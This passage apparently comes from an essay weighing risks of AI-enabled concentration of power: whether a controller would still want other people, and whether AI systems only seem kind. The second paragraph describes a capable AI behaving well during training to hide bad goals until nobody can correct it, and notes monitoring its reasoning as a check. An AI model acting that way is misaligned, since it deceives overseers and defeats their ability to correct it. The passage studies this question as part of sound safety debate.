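This led to a dispute about whether a controller would want other people at all. One side argued that once people's physical needs are met, most of what they want comes from other people, such as love, admiration or even fear, and that simulations would not satisfy them. The other side replied that wealthy people keep adding to what they consider needs, such as air conditioning, and that a dictator might find AI companions funnier, friendlier and more attractive than humans. A controller who wanted people around might want them to be afraid, and if the second side is right, even a sociable controller might have no use for the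 rest of humanity.

Others questioned whether AI systems are as kind as they seem, because a capable system would gain by behaving well during training even if its goals were bad. Its good behaviour would therefore reveal little about what it would do once nobody could correct it. Glaucon made the same objection to taking people's praise of justice at face value. Davidson answers that developers can monitor an AI's reasoning as well as its conduct, which nobody can do with a human candidate for power. But there are centuries of records of how humans have treated people who could not resist them, and no comparable record for a superintelligence.
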